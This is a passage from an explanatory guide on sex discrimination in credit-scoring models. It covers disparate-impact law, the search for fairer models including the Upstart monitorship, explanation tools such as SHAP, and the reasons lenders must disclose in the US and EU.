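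Ovchinnikov's own summary, *How Anti-Discriminatory Measures Can Worsen AI Bias* (INSEAD Knowledge), reports that without gender data, discrimination increased nearly 2.8 times and profits were about 0.25 percent lower. *AI Bias* (Smith School of Business) reports that in one simulation, letting the lender use gender cut women's rejection rate by 30 to 50 percent and left men's unchanged.

The researchers behind the 2.8 figure measured discrimination by comparing women's and men's "positive predictive value", the share of approved applicants who repay. This is 100% minus the default rate among borrowers, so it has the same weakness. Even a perfect model would usually leave a gap between the sexes, so a gap 2.8 times as large does not mean 2.8 times as much unfair treatment. The comparison between laws is still informative, because the pool of applicants stayed the same and only the rules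 for building the model changed. The fall in women's rejections is easier to interpret.

Kelley and colleagues also found that machine-learning models discriminated less than logistic regression, and that the discrimination had a different cause. In logistic regression, the other inputs absorb part of the effect of the missing variable, as they did with the European car loans. In the machine-learning models, leaving out gender changed which inputs the training procedure selected and how it combined them. If an input is useful mainly in combination with gender, the procedure may drop it when gender is left out. An investigator who finds poor calibration should therefore check which inputs the developers' software kept and which it discarded.

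### Ignoring sex or getting the risk right

Adding sex to a model could correct this sort of error, but a lender that did so would commit disparate treatment under ECOA. In the earlier example, the man and woman have identical inputs, but his true risk is 10 percent and hers is 8 percent. If the lender charges them the same, it charges her too much for her risk or him too little. If it prices each of them correctly, it charges him more because he is a man. The lender can treat identical applications the same and also price risk correctly only if it finds another input that explains why their risks differ. Coots and colleagues suggest that access to informal financial help might be such an input, but they don't know whether it is, and a lender would have trouble recording it.

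Supporters of using sex in credit scoring can argue that the present rule makes careful women pay for other people's defaults and may keep some of them from getting a loan at all. Innovations for Poverty Action's *MIT Technology Review on IPA Study on Gender-Specific Credit Scoring* (2019) mentions a Dominican Republic study in which 93 percent of women had higher scores when women and men had separate models. Supporters can add that lenders already judge applicants by the records of similar people, and that including sex would make the comparison closer.

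The case against using sex in the score is that an applicant can pay down a debt but can't change the average behaviour of her sex. The Finnish tribunal objected in the Svea Ekonomi case that a reckless woman would gain from other women's good records, while a careful man would lose. If greater accuracy justifies using sex, it also justifies charging women more wherever they default more. In the online lender's case, the simulated model that used race and gender cut Black borrowers' approval rate by 3 percentage points and raised their average interest rate by 0.8 points. Anyone who favours using sex because it helps women has to explain why the same reasoning would not justify that model.

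European law has moved towards ignoring sex. The 2004 directive let member states allow different insurance premiums and benefits for women and men when accurate statistics supported them. The EU's Court of Justice struck down that exception in 2011 in *Test-Achats*.

A lender can't easily get around the ban by estimating sex, either. Kelley and colleagues predicted applicants' gender from their other data with up to 91 percent accuracy, and using the prediction in the lending model removed almost 70 percent of the measured discrimination. In the United States, Regulation B's new commentary would treat this as discrimination, because the lender would be choosing a stand-in variable in order to advantage women. Rebalancing the training data so that women count for more also reduced the gap, without giving the model anyone's sex.

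When Andreeva and Matuszyk removed gender and the variables most closely associated with it, the model became significantly less accurate.

The ban on using sex applies to the lending decision, so an investigator may still use sex to test the model. If the test shows that a lender overstates women's risk, the result supports a disparate impact claim where the law recognises such claims. The result does not by itself show intent, because a developer who followed the law and left out sex could produce the same error unknowingly.

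## Judging the lender's justification and looking for a fairer model

Where the law recognises disparate impact, a gap between women's and men's results is enough to start an inquiry but not to decide it. The investigator still has to judge the lender's reasons and look for a fairer alternative.

### Who has to prove what

US courts use three steps that they first developed in employment cases. In the earlier example, the applicant must first show that the two-year job rule causes a statistically significant gap in approvals. The lender must then show that the rule serves a legitimate business need, such as predicting default. If the lender succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that an alternative, perhaps counting total years in work, would meet the same need with a smaller gap. The Federal Reserve Board added these burdens of proof to Regulation B's official commentary in 1985,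 according to the National Fair Housing Alliance, and they stayed there until the 2026 rule.

The last step, finding a fairer model, is difficult for an applicant, who has neither the lender's model nor the data behind it. A regulator can demand both, or tell the lender to do the search.

European law places a heavier burden of proof on the lender. Under the 2004 directive, once an applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the lender must prove that its rule was appropriate and necessary. The lender will struggle to show necessity if a fairer rule would have worked. Great Britain's Equality Act shifts the burden in much the same way.

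### What counts as a legitimate need

US courts have accepted only creditworthiness as a need that justifies a disparity in lending, according to Coots and colleagues. They cite a 1997 decision that required a lender's practice to have a "manifest relationship" to creditworthiness. In *Miller v. Countrywide* (2008), the lender argued that competitive "market forces" explained why Black borrowers got worse terms than white borrowers. The court rejected this argument because accepting it would let lenders set prices on subjective grounds unrelated to creditworthiness. A lender that charged women more because they compared fewer offers would face the same objection, since shopping habits don't show whether someone will repay.

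The limits of a legitimate need are less settled than this suggests. The FDIC's 2024 manual allowed lenders to cite cost and profitability as justifications. Upstart, an online platform that arranges personal loans for banks and investors, predicts early repayment as well as default. A borrower who repays early is an excellent credit risk but less profitable, because she pays less interest. Relman Colfax, a law firm that examined Upstart's model, concluded in *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) that predicting both would probably count as a legitimate need, but noted that some people define the term more narrowly.

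A lender can usually show that its model as a whole predicts default, but may find that harder to show for a single input. The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025) describes car lenders, some with more than a thousand inputs in a model, that kept any input that seemed to add accuracy without checking how much it added. An investigator can ask the lender to retrain the model without job length and report how much its predictions worsen. If they barely worsen, the lender has little need for the input. The lender also has little need for an input that predicts default only because it carries information about sex, like the store card in the earlier example.

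Some lenders rely on past default rates instead. A lawyer at one institution told Black and colleagues that the institution considered a model low-risk if its predictions did not widen the historical gap in defaults between groups. In a sex discrimination case, that defence could work against the lender where women have defaulted less often than men, because their record can't explain why the lender approves fewer of them.

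### How to search for a fairer model

A less discriminatory alternative can be a new model or a change to the lender's policy for using the existing one. Whoever runs the search should first divide past applications into three sets, one for training candidate models, one for choosing among them, and one for a final check.

The traditional method is "drop-one" analysis. The lender removes one input, retrains the model, measures accuracy and disparity, then puts the input back and tries the next. Most of the people Black and colleagues asked about searches said this was their main method, though one engineer called it "old school" and said it no longer worked. In a model with hundreds of overlapping inputs, the others can often make up for the missing one. Replacing an input may work better than removing it. For example, the number of years someone has worked in the past ten could preserve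 most of the information about steady employment without penalising a mother who has just changed jobs.

Another method uses the random choices usually made in training, such as which past borrowers to include. Because of these choices, running the same procedure twice produces two slightly different models, which may be equally accurate overall but refuse different people. Researchers call this model multiplicity. A lender can train thousands of models and, from those that are accurate enough, pick the one with the smallest gap between groups. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) recommends also comparing different families of model, and demonstrates the approach on mortgage lending.

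The lender can also change what the training procedure tries to achieve. Normally it minimises prediction error. With a fairness term, it minimises something like

$$\text{prediction error} + \lambda \times |\text{women's average score} - \text{men's average score}|$$

A larger $\lambda$ gives more weight to closing the gap and less to accuracy. In a related method, adversarial debiasing, a second model detects disparities in the first model's output, and training adjusts the first model to reduce them.

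Finally, the lender can move the cut-off. Lowering it can raise the adverse impact ratio, as in the earlier example with bell-shaped scores, but the lender would also take on many riskier borrowers. Lowering it only for women would be disparate treatment.

A lenient model can look fairer simply by approving more people, so it helps to compare candidate models at cut-offs that approve the same number. The table shows invented results for the card lender, with 10,000 male and 8,000 female applicants. Each model approves 10,320 people.

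| Candidate | Men approved | Women approved | Adverse impact ratio | Expected defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 60.0% | 54.0% | 0.90 | 516 |
| Without job length | 59.0% | 55.3% | 0.94 | 548 |
| Years worked in the past ten instead of job length | 58.8% | 55.5% | 0.94 | 520 |
| With a fairness term | 57.8% | 56.8% | 0.98 | 575 |

Replacing job length leads to 120 more approvals for women and only four more defaults, so the lender would have trouble defending its current model. Adding the fairness term leads to 220 more approvals for women but 59 more defaults. If each default costs $3,000, the total is $177,000, which gives the lender a real argument against adding it. The default figures would be partly guesswork even with real data, because nobody knows whether the people the current model refused would have repaid.

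### How much accuracy the lender must give up

US law has never set a figure for how much a lender must give up to use a fairer model. Before the 2026 rule, the test in Regulation B's commentary was whether the lender's need could "reasonably be achieved as well" by less disparate means. Some courts ask whether the alternative is "equally effective", a phrase from *Wards Cove*, and Relman Colfax cites one that took this to mean comparable, not identical. The Department of Housing and Urban Development has changed its position under the Fair Housing Act. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the department stressed in 2020 that firms need not accept "materially greater costs", then said in 2023 that some added cost would not by itself rule out an alternative.

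Lenders set their own limits on how much performance they will give up for a fairer model. Black and colleagues heard of some that would accept a loss of 1 or 2 percent and others that would accept none. One interviewee had worked with modellers who argued that a change of 0.000001 in the AUC was meaningful.

Regulators can compare the accuracy a lender would lose by using a fairer model with the losses it already accepts elsewhere. Models become less accurate as the economy and the applicants change, and a lender may let performance fall by 2.5 or 5 percent before it rebuilds one. Another interviewee asked why a loss that is acceptable there should be unacceptable when it reduces discrimination. The lender could fairly answer that it accepts gradual decline because rebuilding is expensive, and that starting with a weaker model would add a second loss to the first. But that doesn't justify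 refusing to give up any accuracy.

How much accuracy a lender loses by switching to a fairer model also depends on which model it uses now. *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) compared models on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe. The disadvantaged group was defined by ethnic and socioeconomic background, not sex. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.734 and an impact ratio of 0.67. A neural network had a higher AUC, 0.792, but a lower impact ratio, 0.58. Adversarial debiasing produced an AUC of 0.765 and an impact ratio of 0.84. A lender using the logistic regression could therefore improve on both measures by switching to the debiased model, while one using the neural network would improve its impact ratio but lose some accuracy.

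### The Upstart monitorship

The most detailed public account of such a search comes from Upstart. In 2020 two advocacy groups, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, objected to the platform's use of applicants' education data. Upstart agreed to let Relman Colfax examine its model and publish reports. The firm worked with statisticians from BLDS, which later sued the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau over the 2026 rule.

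The monitor searched for an alternative model only if a group's adverse impact ratio was below 0.90. Upstart approved women less often than men, but their ratio stayed above that threshold, so the search concerned only Black applicants. The card lender in the example has a ratio of exactly 0.90, so it would not have prompted a search either.

The monitor tried many combinations of inputs and training settings. It would not recommend a model that created a significant new gap for another group, such as women, or that predicted their risk meaningfully less accurately. It measured performance with Upstart's own error metric, which covers both default and early repayment. By its estimate, chance alone could easily move the current model's average error by 10 points in either direction, so it treated any alternative within 10 points as comparable. Two candidates stood out:

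| Compared with the current model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Applicants accepting loans | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Improved | Improved to at least 0.90 |

The monitor favoured Model 2, which was as good as the current model at identifying people who would default. The profit estimates assume that the current model's predictions are correct, although the monitor found that this model predicted too many defaults. However, both alternatives led to more loans, so greater leniency may explain part of the improvement in the ratios. Upstart updated its model before the analysis was finished, and Model 2 never went into use.

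Upstart rejected the 10-point standard, and the two sides were still at an impasse when the project ended, according to Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024). Their disagreement was partly statistical. Suppose the current model's error on five batches of loans is 480, 495, 500, 505 and 520, and the alternative's is 3 points higher on every batch. Upstart would compare the models batch by batch, find the same difference each time and conclude that the alternative is worse. The monitor would treat the two as equivalent because the current model's average of 500 is uncertain by about 6.5 points, which is more than the 3-point difference.

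Upstart's method is better for finding out which model is more accurate, because it tests both on the same borrowers. But a real difference can still be too small to matter, which was the monitor's main point. The monitor's standard, however, depends on how much testing the lender does. The monitor calculated a margin of about 10 points with five batches and about 5 points with 15, though the loss that investors could afford was the same. An investigator would do better to agree on a tolerable loss in money or defaults, then use the batch-by-batch comparison to see whether the alternative model exceeds it.

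Upstart argued that it couldn't accept even small losses of accuracy because it depends on outside investors, but it adopted most of the monitor's other recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold and a test before every model update. The monitor warned that if a lender accepts only alternatives that match the current model exactly, it will rarely adopt any, and its testing may become "window-dressing". The current model has an advantage because its developers optimised it for the same measure used to judge the alternatives.

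### The January 2025 examinations

Federal examiners have also searched for fairer models. In January 2025 the CFPB reported on examinations of credit card lenders whose scoring models contributed to worse outcomes for Black and Hispanic applicants. Its staff used open-source debiasing software to build alternatives, keeping the lenders' credit strategy and type of algorithm. For most of the models they reviewed, they found an alternative that appeared to meaningfully reduce disparities while keeping comparable accuracy.

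The examiners told the lenders to search for alternatives themselves, write down the business need each model served, set a standard for judging whether an alternative met that need, and record why they chose the model they did. The lenders had begun to comply when the Bureau published its findings. The findings suggest that lenders can often find fairer models if they search, but the Bureau did not publish the number of models, the size of the improvements, the loss of accuracy or any results for women.

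The Bureau has since dropped the policy behind these instructions. Black and colleagues quote a later Bureau memo that ruled out bias assessments "based solely on statistical evidence", and the 2026 rule then removed the effects test from Regulation B, so the Bureau can no longer cite that test to order a search for a fairer model. A state investigator who can still enforce disparate-impact law could use the same method and list of records.

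### Whether a fairer model stays fairer

*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that, with some effort, developers can almost certainly find a model that is less discriminatory than the one they started with and just as accurate. But the improvement may be small, and an apparent improvement may be luck. Suppose a lender trains 500 models that all have a true gap of six percentage points, and measures each gap with an independent random error of about one point. The best model will seem to have a gap of only about three points, but its measured gap on new applicants will be about six. The final check therefore needs applicants whose data was not used to choose the model.

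Hays and colleagues tested how much retraining can reduce disparity. They drew samples of 3,000 people from public data on income, employment and mortgages, trained thousands of models on each sample, and measured the gap in outcomes between white people and others. The fairest and least fair models often differed by about 20 percent in disparity but usually by less than 5 percent in accuracy. The researchers measured both on the full data, so the differences were not just noise in a small test set. But after about 60 models, each additional one reduced the gap by only hundredths of a percent. Lenders often train on far more data, which would probably make their models more alike and retraining less useful.

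The researchers also worked out when a lender can reasonably stop. If the smallest gap after $t$ models is $u$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected improvement from training one more is no larger than

$$u \times \left[1 - \left(\frac{t-1}{\delta} + 1\right)^{-1/(t-1)}\right]$$

If a lender trains 500 models and the smallest gap among them is six percentage points, the expected improvement from more of the same random retraining is at most 0.11 points, with 95 percent confidence. The lender could show this to a regulator as evidence that it had searched enough. But the guarantee doesn't cover other changes, such as replacing job length, which closes half the gap. An investigator should therefore ask what the lender varied as well as how many models it trained.

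Relman Colfax trained a baseline model and a fairer alternative on Upstart loans made before December 2018. The alternative's error was 8.9 points higher on other loans from the same period, but only 0.4 points higher on loans from early 2019. This suggests that a small accuracy advantage in development can disappear once a model is in use. The test was imperfect because Relman Colfax had used data up to 2021 to choose which inputs to remove, and because the test covered only people who had received loans.

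### Using sex to train the model

Many lenders' lawyers believe that using applicants' sex to build a fairer model would itself be disparate treatment. Black and colleagues found that firms often withhold all demographic data from developers. One engineer described being told to change a model without being allowed to see the test it had failed. Another institution lets developers run an automatic bias check but limits how often, because repeated runs could let them use the hidden data indirectly.

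The usual reply is that the finished model never receives the applicant's sex. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), an employment case, the Supreme Court ruled against a city that discarded the results of a promotion exam because too few minority candidates had passed. But it also said that before giving a test, employers may consider how to design it to give people of every race a fair opportunity. A lender could argue that comparing models before using any of them is the same kind of design work.

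This reply is stronger for some methods than for others. If a lender replaces time in a job with a better measure of steady work, it can defend the change without mentioning sex. Adding a fairness term to the model's training is riskier, because training may close the gap by giving extra points for something women tend to have, such as the clothing chain's store card. The lender would risk breaking Regulation B's new rule on stand-in variables. An investigator should check which inputs gained weight in the fairer model, and whether they predict default among women and men separately.

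Some lenders use demographic data only to choose among models they have already trained. The compliance staff at one engineer's firm approved this because it kept the data at "arm's length" from training. Although this avoids fitting the model to applicants' sex, a man could still object that the lender chose the model to approve more women. A lender in New Jersey could therefore face a state claim if it ignores a fairer model and a federal claim if it adopts one to approve more women.

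## Using explanation tools to trace a decision or a gap

An investigator with a copy of the lender's model can use explanation software to trace its results to particular inputs. These tools calculate different things, so a tool built to explain one refusal is little help in finding out why women score lower than men.

| Question | Tool | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the lender refuse this applicant? | Feature attribution | The points she gained or lost on each input, compared with a chosen reference |
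| What would have changed the decision? | Counterfactual explanation | A different set of facts that the model would have approved |
| Which inputs produce the gap between women and men? | Group decomposition | Each input's contribution to the difference in average scores |

Suppose a lender's score starts at 600, adds 3 points for each year of credit history and subtracts 1 point for each percentage point of card utilisation, the share of a borrower's card limits in use. The lender refuses anyone who scores below 590. Half of its applicants are women.

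| | Average history | Average utilisation | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 9 years | 32% | 595 |
| Men | 13 years | 30% | 609 |
| Everyone | 11 years | 31% | 602 |
| One refused woman | 4 years | 50% | 562 |

### Why the lender refused her

Feature attribution divides the distance between her score and a reference score among the inputs. In a model that simply adds up points, each input's contribution is

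$$\text{weight} \times (\text{her value} - \text{reference value})$$

If the reference is the average applicant, she loses 3 × (11 − 4) = 21 points for her short history and 50 − 31 = 19 points for her high utilisation. These add up to the 40 points between her score and the average.

The result depends on the reference. Compared with the average man, she loses 27 points for history and 20 for utilisation. Both calculations are correct, but they make different comparisons, so an investigator should always record which reference the software used.

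### What would have changed the decision

She missed the cut-off by 28 points. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have closed this gap, such as cutting her utilisation from 50 to 22 percent. Cutting it to 25 percent and having another year of history would also have been enough. With no change in utilisation, she would have to wait more than nine years.

The applicant's short credit history lowered her score the most, but paying down her cards is the quickest way for her to get approved. Advice based on attribution alone could therefore be poor.

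With more inputs, there may be thousands of possible changes, so software searches for a small one. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed this approach in 2017. If $x$ is the applicant's data, the software looks for an alternative $x'$ that minimises

$$\text{distance}(x, x') \quad \text{such that} \quad \text{score}(x') \geq \text{cut-off}$$

Someone has to decide how to measure the distance between two credit profiles, such as how many points of credit utilisation count as much as a year of credit history. The software also needs a list of facts that an applicant can't change, or its suggested changes may include impossible ones, such as being older.

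An investigator can use the same idea to test whether a suspected mistake changed the decision. Suppose the applicant asked the lender to consider a card in her former husband's name, which she had used and helped to repay for 14 years, and the lender broke Regulation B by ignoring her request. Rerunning the model with 14 years of history gives her 592 points, enough for approval, so the omission caused the refusal. If the same correction had given her only 580, the lender would still have broken the rule, but she would have been refused anyway.

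### Which inputs produce the gap

Men score 14 points more than women on average. For a model that adds up points, the decomposition is

$$\text{gap} = \sum_i \text{weight}_i \times (\text{men's average}_i - \text{women's average}_i)$$

History contributes 3 × (13 − 9) = 12 points to the gap between women and men, and utilisation contributes the other 2. Utilisation therefore explains only a seventh of the gap, although it accounted for almost half of this woman's low score. An investigator who looked for the most common reason for individual refusals could easily spend months on the wrong input.

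An input adds to the gap only if it affects the score and differs between women and men. If women and men miss payments equally often, missed payments add nothing to the gap, even if they are the most important input in the model.

Contributions can also have opposite signs. Suppose the lender adds an input for missed payments, and women's better records earn them 5 points more than men. The gap falls to 9 points, but history still contributes 12. Reporting that history explains "133 percent of the gap" would confuse most readers, so listing the contributions in points is better.

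The decomposition identifies where to look but does not settle whether the lender may use the input.

### How SHAP handles more complicated models

In many machine-learning models, the effect of one input depends on the others. Suppose the lender subtracts another 30 points from anyone with both less than five years of history and more than 40 percent utilisation. The refused woman now scores 532, which is 70 points below the average applicant. Neither input alone triggers the penalty, so it is unclear how to divide it between them.

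SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, solves this by changing the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the results. It adapts a method that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a joint gain among the people who produced it. Here, the software starts with the average applicant's values and replaces them with the woman's:

| Order of replacement | Effect of history | Effect of utilisation |
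|---|---|---|
| History, then utilisation | −21 | −49 |
| Utilisation, then history | −51 | −19 |
| Average (SHAP value) | −36 | −34 |

Whichever input changes last triggers the penalty, so averaging gives each of them half. For a model with $n$ inputs, the general formula for the contribution of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

$S$ is any set of the other inputs, and $v(S)$ is the model's result when the inputs in $S$ have the applicant's values and the rest have reference values. Software usually takes the reference values from a sample of applicants and averages over them. Ten inputs can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, so the software tests only some of the combinations or uses shortcuts for particular kinds of model, such as those built from decision trees.

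An applicant's SHAP values always add up to the difference between their result and the reference result, so they can also be used to break down a gap between women and men. The investigator averages each feature's SHAP values separately for women and men, then subtracts one average from the other. In the original example without the penalty, history averages −6 for women and +6 for men, which gives the same 12 points as before.

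The investigator should check which result the software is explaining, because for a model that predicts default, the software often divides up the weighted sum inside the formula rather than the probability. To break down the gap in approvals rather than scores, the investigator can run SHAP on the decision, coded as 1 for approval and 0 for refusal.

*Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring* (Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari, 2026) compared women's and men's SHAP values using data on 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan. The researchers trained logistic regressions and tree-based models without gender as an input. Age and marital status mattered more to predictions for women, and education mattered more for men. The researchers concluded that the models relied on different signals for each gender, and that this was hidden discrimination.

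That conclusion goes further than the evidence. A model without gender applies the same formula to everyone, but SHAP values can still differ between women and men because their ages, or their combinations of age and debt, differ. In the two-input example, history lowers women's scores and raises men's even though each year adds 3 points to everyone's score. The adverse impact ratios in the Taiwanese study were also close to 1, so there was little gap to explain. Its results are better evidence that some inputs carry information about gender. A second model could predict a customer's gender with an AUC of up to 0.65, though the best result appears to have used age and marital status as well as financial data.

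Lenders can also build models that need less explaining. Kanziga and colleagues start with a logistic regression, whose weights anyone can read, and add a machine-learning correction. They use SHAP on the correction only when it makes up more than 30 percent of the combined size of the two parts. In East African survey data, people with no more than primary education were 32 percentage points more likely to receive these harder-to-explain predictions than people with more schooling, but there was almost no difference between women and men. The model predicted who had a bank account, not who would default, so the pattern may differ for loans.

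### A fairness test that also finds the inputs

Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin (2022), in *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models*, combined a statistical test for a gap with a search for the inputs behind it. The test counts approvals and refusals for women and men, and compares these counts with what the lender would have produced if approval had no connection with gender:

$$F = \sum \frac{(\text{observed} - \text{expected})^2}{\text{expected}}$$

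If the card lender from earlier sections had approved both sexes at its overall rate, it would have approved about 4,587 women instead of 4,320. Summing over all four groups gives $F$ = 65, far above 3.84, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The same formula can test other definitions of fairness. An investigator can compare women and men within groups of similar risk, or only among people who later repaid, and add up the results. Comparing defaults between women and men with similar scores tests calibration.

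If the test finds a gap, the researchers give every applicant the same value for one input, rerun the model without retraining it, and repeat the test. They do this for each possible value of the input, and if the gap stops being statistically significant at any value, they call the input a "candidate variable". In the two-input example, giving every applicant 11 years of history would shrink the gap from 14 points to 2, so history would be an obvious candidate.

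The researchers first tried this on 1,000 German loans. Most models trained without gender passed the tests, but a neural network did not. A decision tree that had passed failed after the researchers slightly changed the settings that limit its size. An investigator should therefore ask for a model's training settings as well as its inputs.

Six of the failing tree's 14 inputs were possible sources of the gap, including the length of the loan, savings and whether the applicant had a telephone. Having a telephone had little connection with either gender or default, but treating everyone as having no telephone removed the significant gap and lowered the AUC only from 0.839 to 0.833. Drop-one analysis, which deletes an input and retrains the tree, was less reliable. The gap remained after the researchers removed credit history, purpose or savings.

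These results show how the method works, but they show little about women. In 2019 the statistician Ulrike Grömping showed that the published code book for the German data was wrong, and that the group usually labelled as women also includes single men. The researchers also tested their models on the loans used to train them.

Their second test used the Taiwanese card data, with 8,575 customers held back for testing. Most models again passed, but a tree-based model and a neural network approved women and men at significantly different rates. Giving every customer the same value for one input, the amount of a previous payment, made the tree-based model's gap insignificant and lowered its AUC only from 0.770 to 0.767.

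This method's main advantage for a regulator is that it works on a finished model, which the regulator may be able to run but not retrain. Its weakness is that it relies on statistical significance, and a gap that is no longer significant may still exist. Because neutralising any one of several inputs can make the gap insignificant, the method identifies inputs that may contribute to the gap but doesn't measure how much each contributes. An investigator could use it to find those inputs, then report how many percentage points the approval gap shrinks when each one is neutralised.

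### Testing the commercial tools

Many lenders buy explanation software instead of writing their own. In 2022 FinRegLab, a non-profit research organisation, and researchers at Stanford published *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, which compared open-source tools and products from seven companies, including SolasAI, which later sued over the 2026 rule. The researchers tested the tools on credit card models built from credit bureau data.

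One test of a tool's reasons for a refusal was to change the inputs it had selected and measure how much the applicant's prediction moved. If changing randomly chosen inputs had as much effect, the tool's selection was no better than chance. Some tools reliably selected inputs that affected the prediction, and others did not. Reliable tools sometimes selected different inputs for the same applicant.

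Several tools could also identify the inputs that contributed most to a gap between groups. But removing those inputs was a poor way to build a fairer model, and automated searches across many models did better. This agrees with what Hurlin and colleagues found when they deleted inputs and retrained the model.

The rankings are out of date because the products have changed since 2022, but an investigator can still use the test. The test needs only a sample of refused applicants, the reasons the lender gave them and a working copy of the model. Lenders may not have run it themselves. In January 2025, CFPB examiners reported that car lenders had not confirmed that their methods for selecting reasons produced accurate results, according to *CFS Bites of the Month*, a review by the law firm Hudson Cook.

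### The reasons US lenders must give

Applicants can't run these tools themselves, so they depend on what the law requires the lender to disclose.

A US lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses, it must give specific reasons or tell her she has a right to ask for them, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*. Lenders usually give reasons using reason codes, which are short standard phrases such as "length of employment" or "too many recent enquiries".

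The CFPB's official commentary on Regulation B requires the lender to disclose the principal reasons for denying credit. It sets no fixed number but advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must be factors the lender actually considered or scored, so telling an applicant that she failed to reach the qualifying score isn't enough. But the lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against her, so a woman who reads "length of credit history" may never learn that the lender ignored every account she shared with her husband.

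The commentary lets lenders choose the reference for selecting reasons. They may compare the applicant with all applicants or with those who scored at or just above the cut-off, among other methods. Suppose people just above the cut-off in the two-input example average 8 years of history and 33 percent utilisation:

| Reference | Points lost for history | Points lost for utilisation | Top reason |
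|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 21 | 19 | History |
| Applicants just above the cut-off | 12 | 17 | Utilisation |

Both answers are lawful. With only two inputs, the lender would probably list both, but with 40 inputs the choice of reference can determine whether a factor appears in the notice. An investigator should calculate every input's contribution instead of relying on the reasons in the notice.

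If the lender used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to disclose any credit score it relied on and the main factors that lowered that score. These factors explain the credit bureau's score, which may be only one input to the lender's own model.

Her other rights depend on where the lender got its data, as PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports for rental histories. If a record of late rent came from a consumer reporting company, she can get a free copy and dispute any errors. If the lender worked out her rent from her bank transactions, she may not have the same rights.

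### When the lender approves her on poor terms

Lenders must give reasons when they take "adverse action", which includes refusing to lend on substantially the terms the applicant requested, unless the lender makes a counteroffer and the applicant accepts it. The Federal Reserve (2021) version of Regulation B, which covers some car dealers, defines the term in the same way as the CFPB's version. Suppose a woman asks for $10,000 at 12 percent, and the lender offers $6,000 at 18 percent. She is entitled to reasons if she turns the offer down, but not if she accepts it because she needs the money.

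Credit card applicants often don't request a particular limit, so a lender that gives them a low one, like those Apple Card customers complained about, hasn't refused what they asked for. But if a cardholder later applies for a higher limit and the lender refuses, that is adverse action, and she can find out why.

Under a separate federal rule, a lender must tell borrowers when their credit reports led to materially worse terms than other borrowers received, unless it gives every applicant a notice with a credit score and general information about scores. Neither notice has to explain how the lender's model set the interest rate. For complaints about prices and limits, an investigator may therefore find no reason codes on file and have to use the stored inputs to calculate how much each one contributed.

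### Federal guidance on complex models

The CFPB once advised lenders in detail on how to explain the decisions of complex models. CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) warned lenders not to use an algorithm so complex that they could not give specific and accurate reasons for its decisions. CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2023) added that ticking the closest item on the Bureau's sample form was not enough if that item did not reflect the real reason. For example, a lender that cut someone's credit limit because of particular purchases could not just write "purchasing history".

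The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* list. As of 2 December 2026, its *Recent updates* page showed no replacement, though the page may not include every circular. The withdrawal did not change Regulation B, which still requires specific and accurate reasons and makes no exception for machine learning. An investigator can therefore still cite the regulation and its commentary, but can no longer cite the circulars as the CFPB's current view.

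Colorado will require more starting 1 January 2027. Banks must disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show customers all the data they used to deny them a loan, and let them correct mistakes (Crosman, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, 2026). The state's Department of Law has since adopted rules that extend the law's definition of financial services to loan servicing and debt collection (PYMNTS, *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, 2026). A list of data would help a woman discover that the lender had left out an account, but not how much the omission affected the decision.

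### The right to an explanation in the European Union

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions about them. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this phrase on 27 February 2025, in a case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of Dun & Bradstreet's automated credit assessment, according to SmarterArticles' blog post *The Hollow Explanation* (2026).

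The court held that the firm must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied", so that she could understand which of her data it had used and how. Neither the algorithm itself nor a description of every step in the calculation would be enough. The court suggested that the firm might only need to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. In the example, the lender could tell the refused woman that it used her credit history and card utilisation, and that it would have approved her with utilisation of 22 percent.

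She could learn more from this than from a US reason code, but it still covers only her own data, so it would not show that history accounts for 12 points of the 14-point gap between women and men.

The new Consumer Credit Directive adds a right to a clear explanation when a lender uses automated processing to assess creditworthiness. The applicant can also ask for a person to review the assessment and the decision. In the review, she could point out a missing account or explain a gap in her employment.

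Lenders and scoring firms often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. The court held in the Austrian case that a firm can't refuse to explain a decision on this ground alone. The firm must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see.

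## When explanations mislead an investigation

Explanation software can calculate correctly and still lead an investigator to the wrong input. In the two-input example, the lender refused a woman who scored 562, below the cut-off of 590, and the software attributed her low score to a short credit history and high card utilisation. How much this explanation helps an investigator depends on what the software compared her with, which model it ran and how people interpret the result.

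### Lawful reasons can still produce a gap

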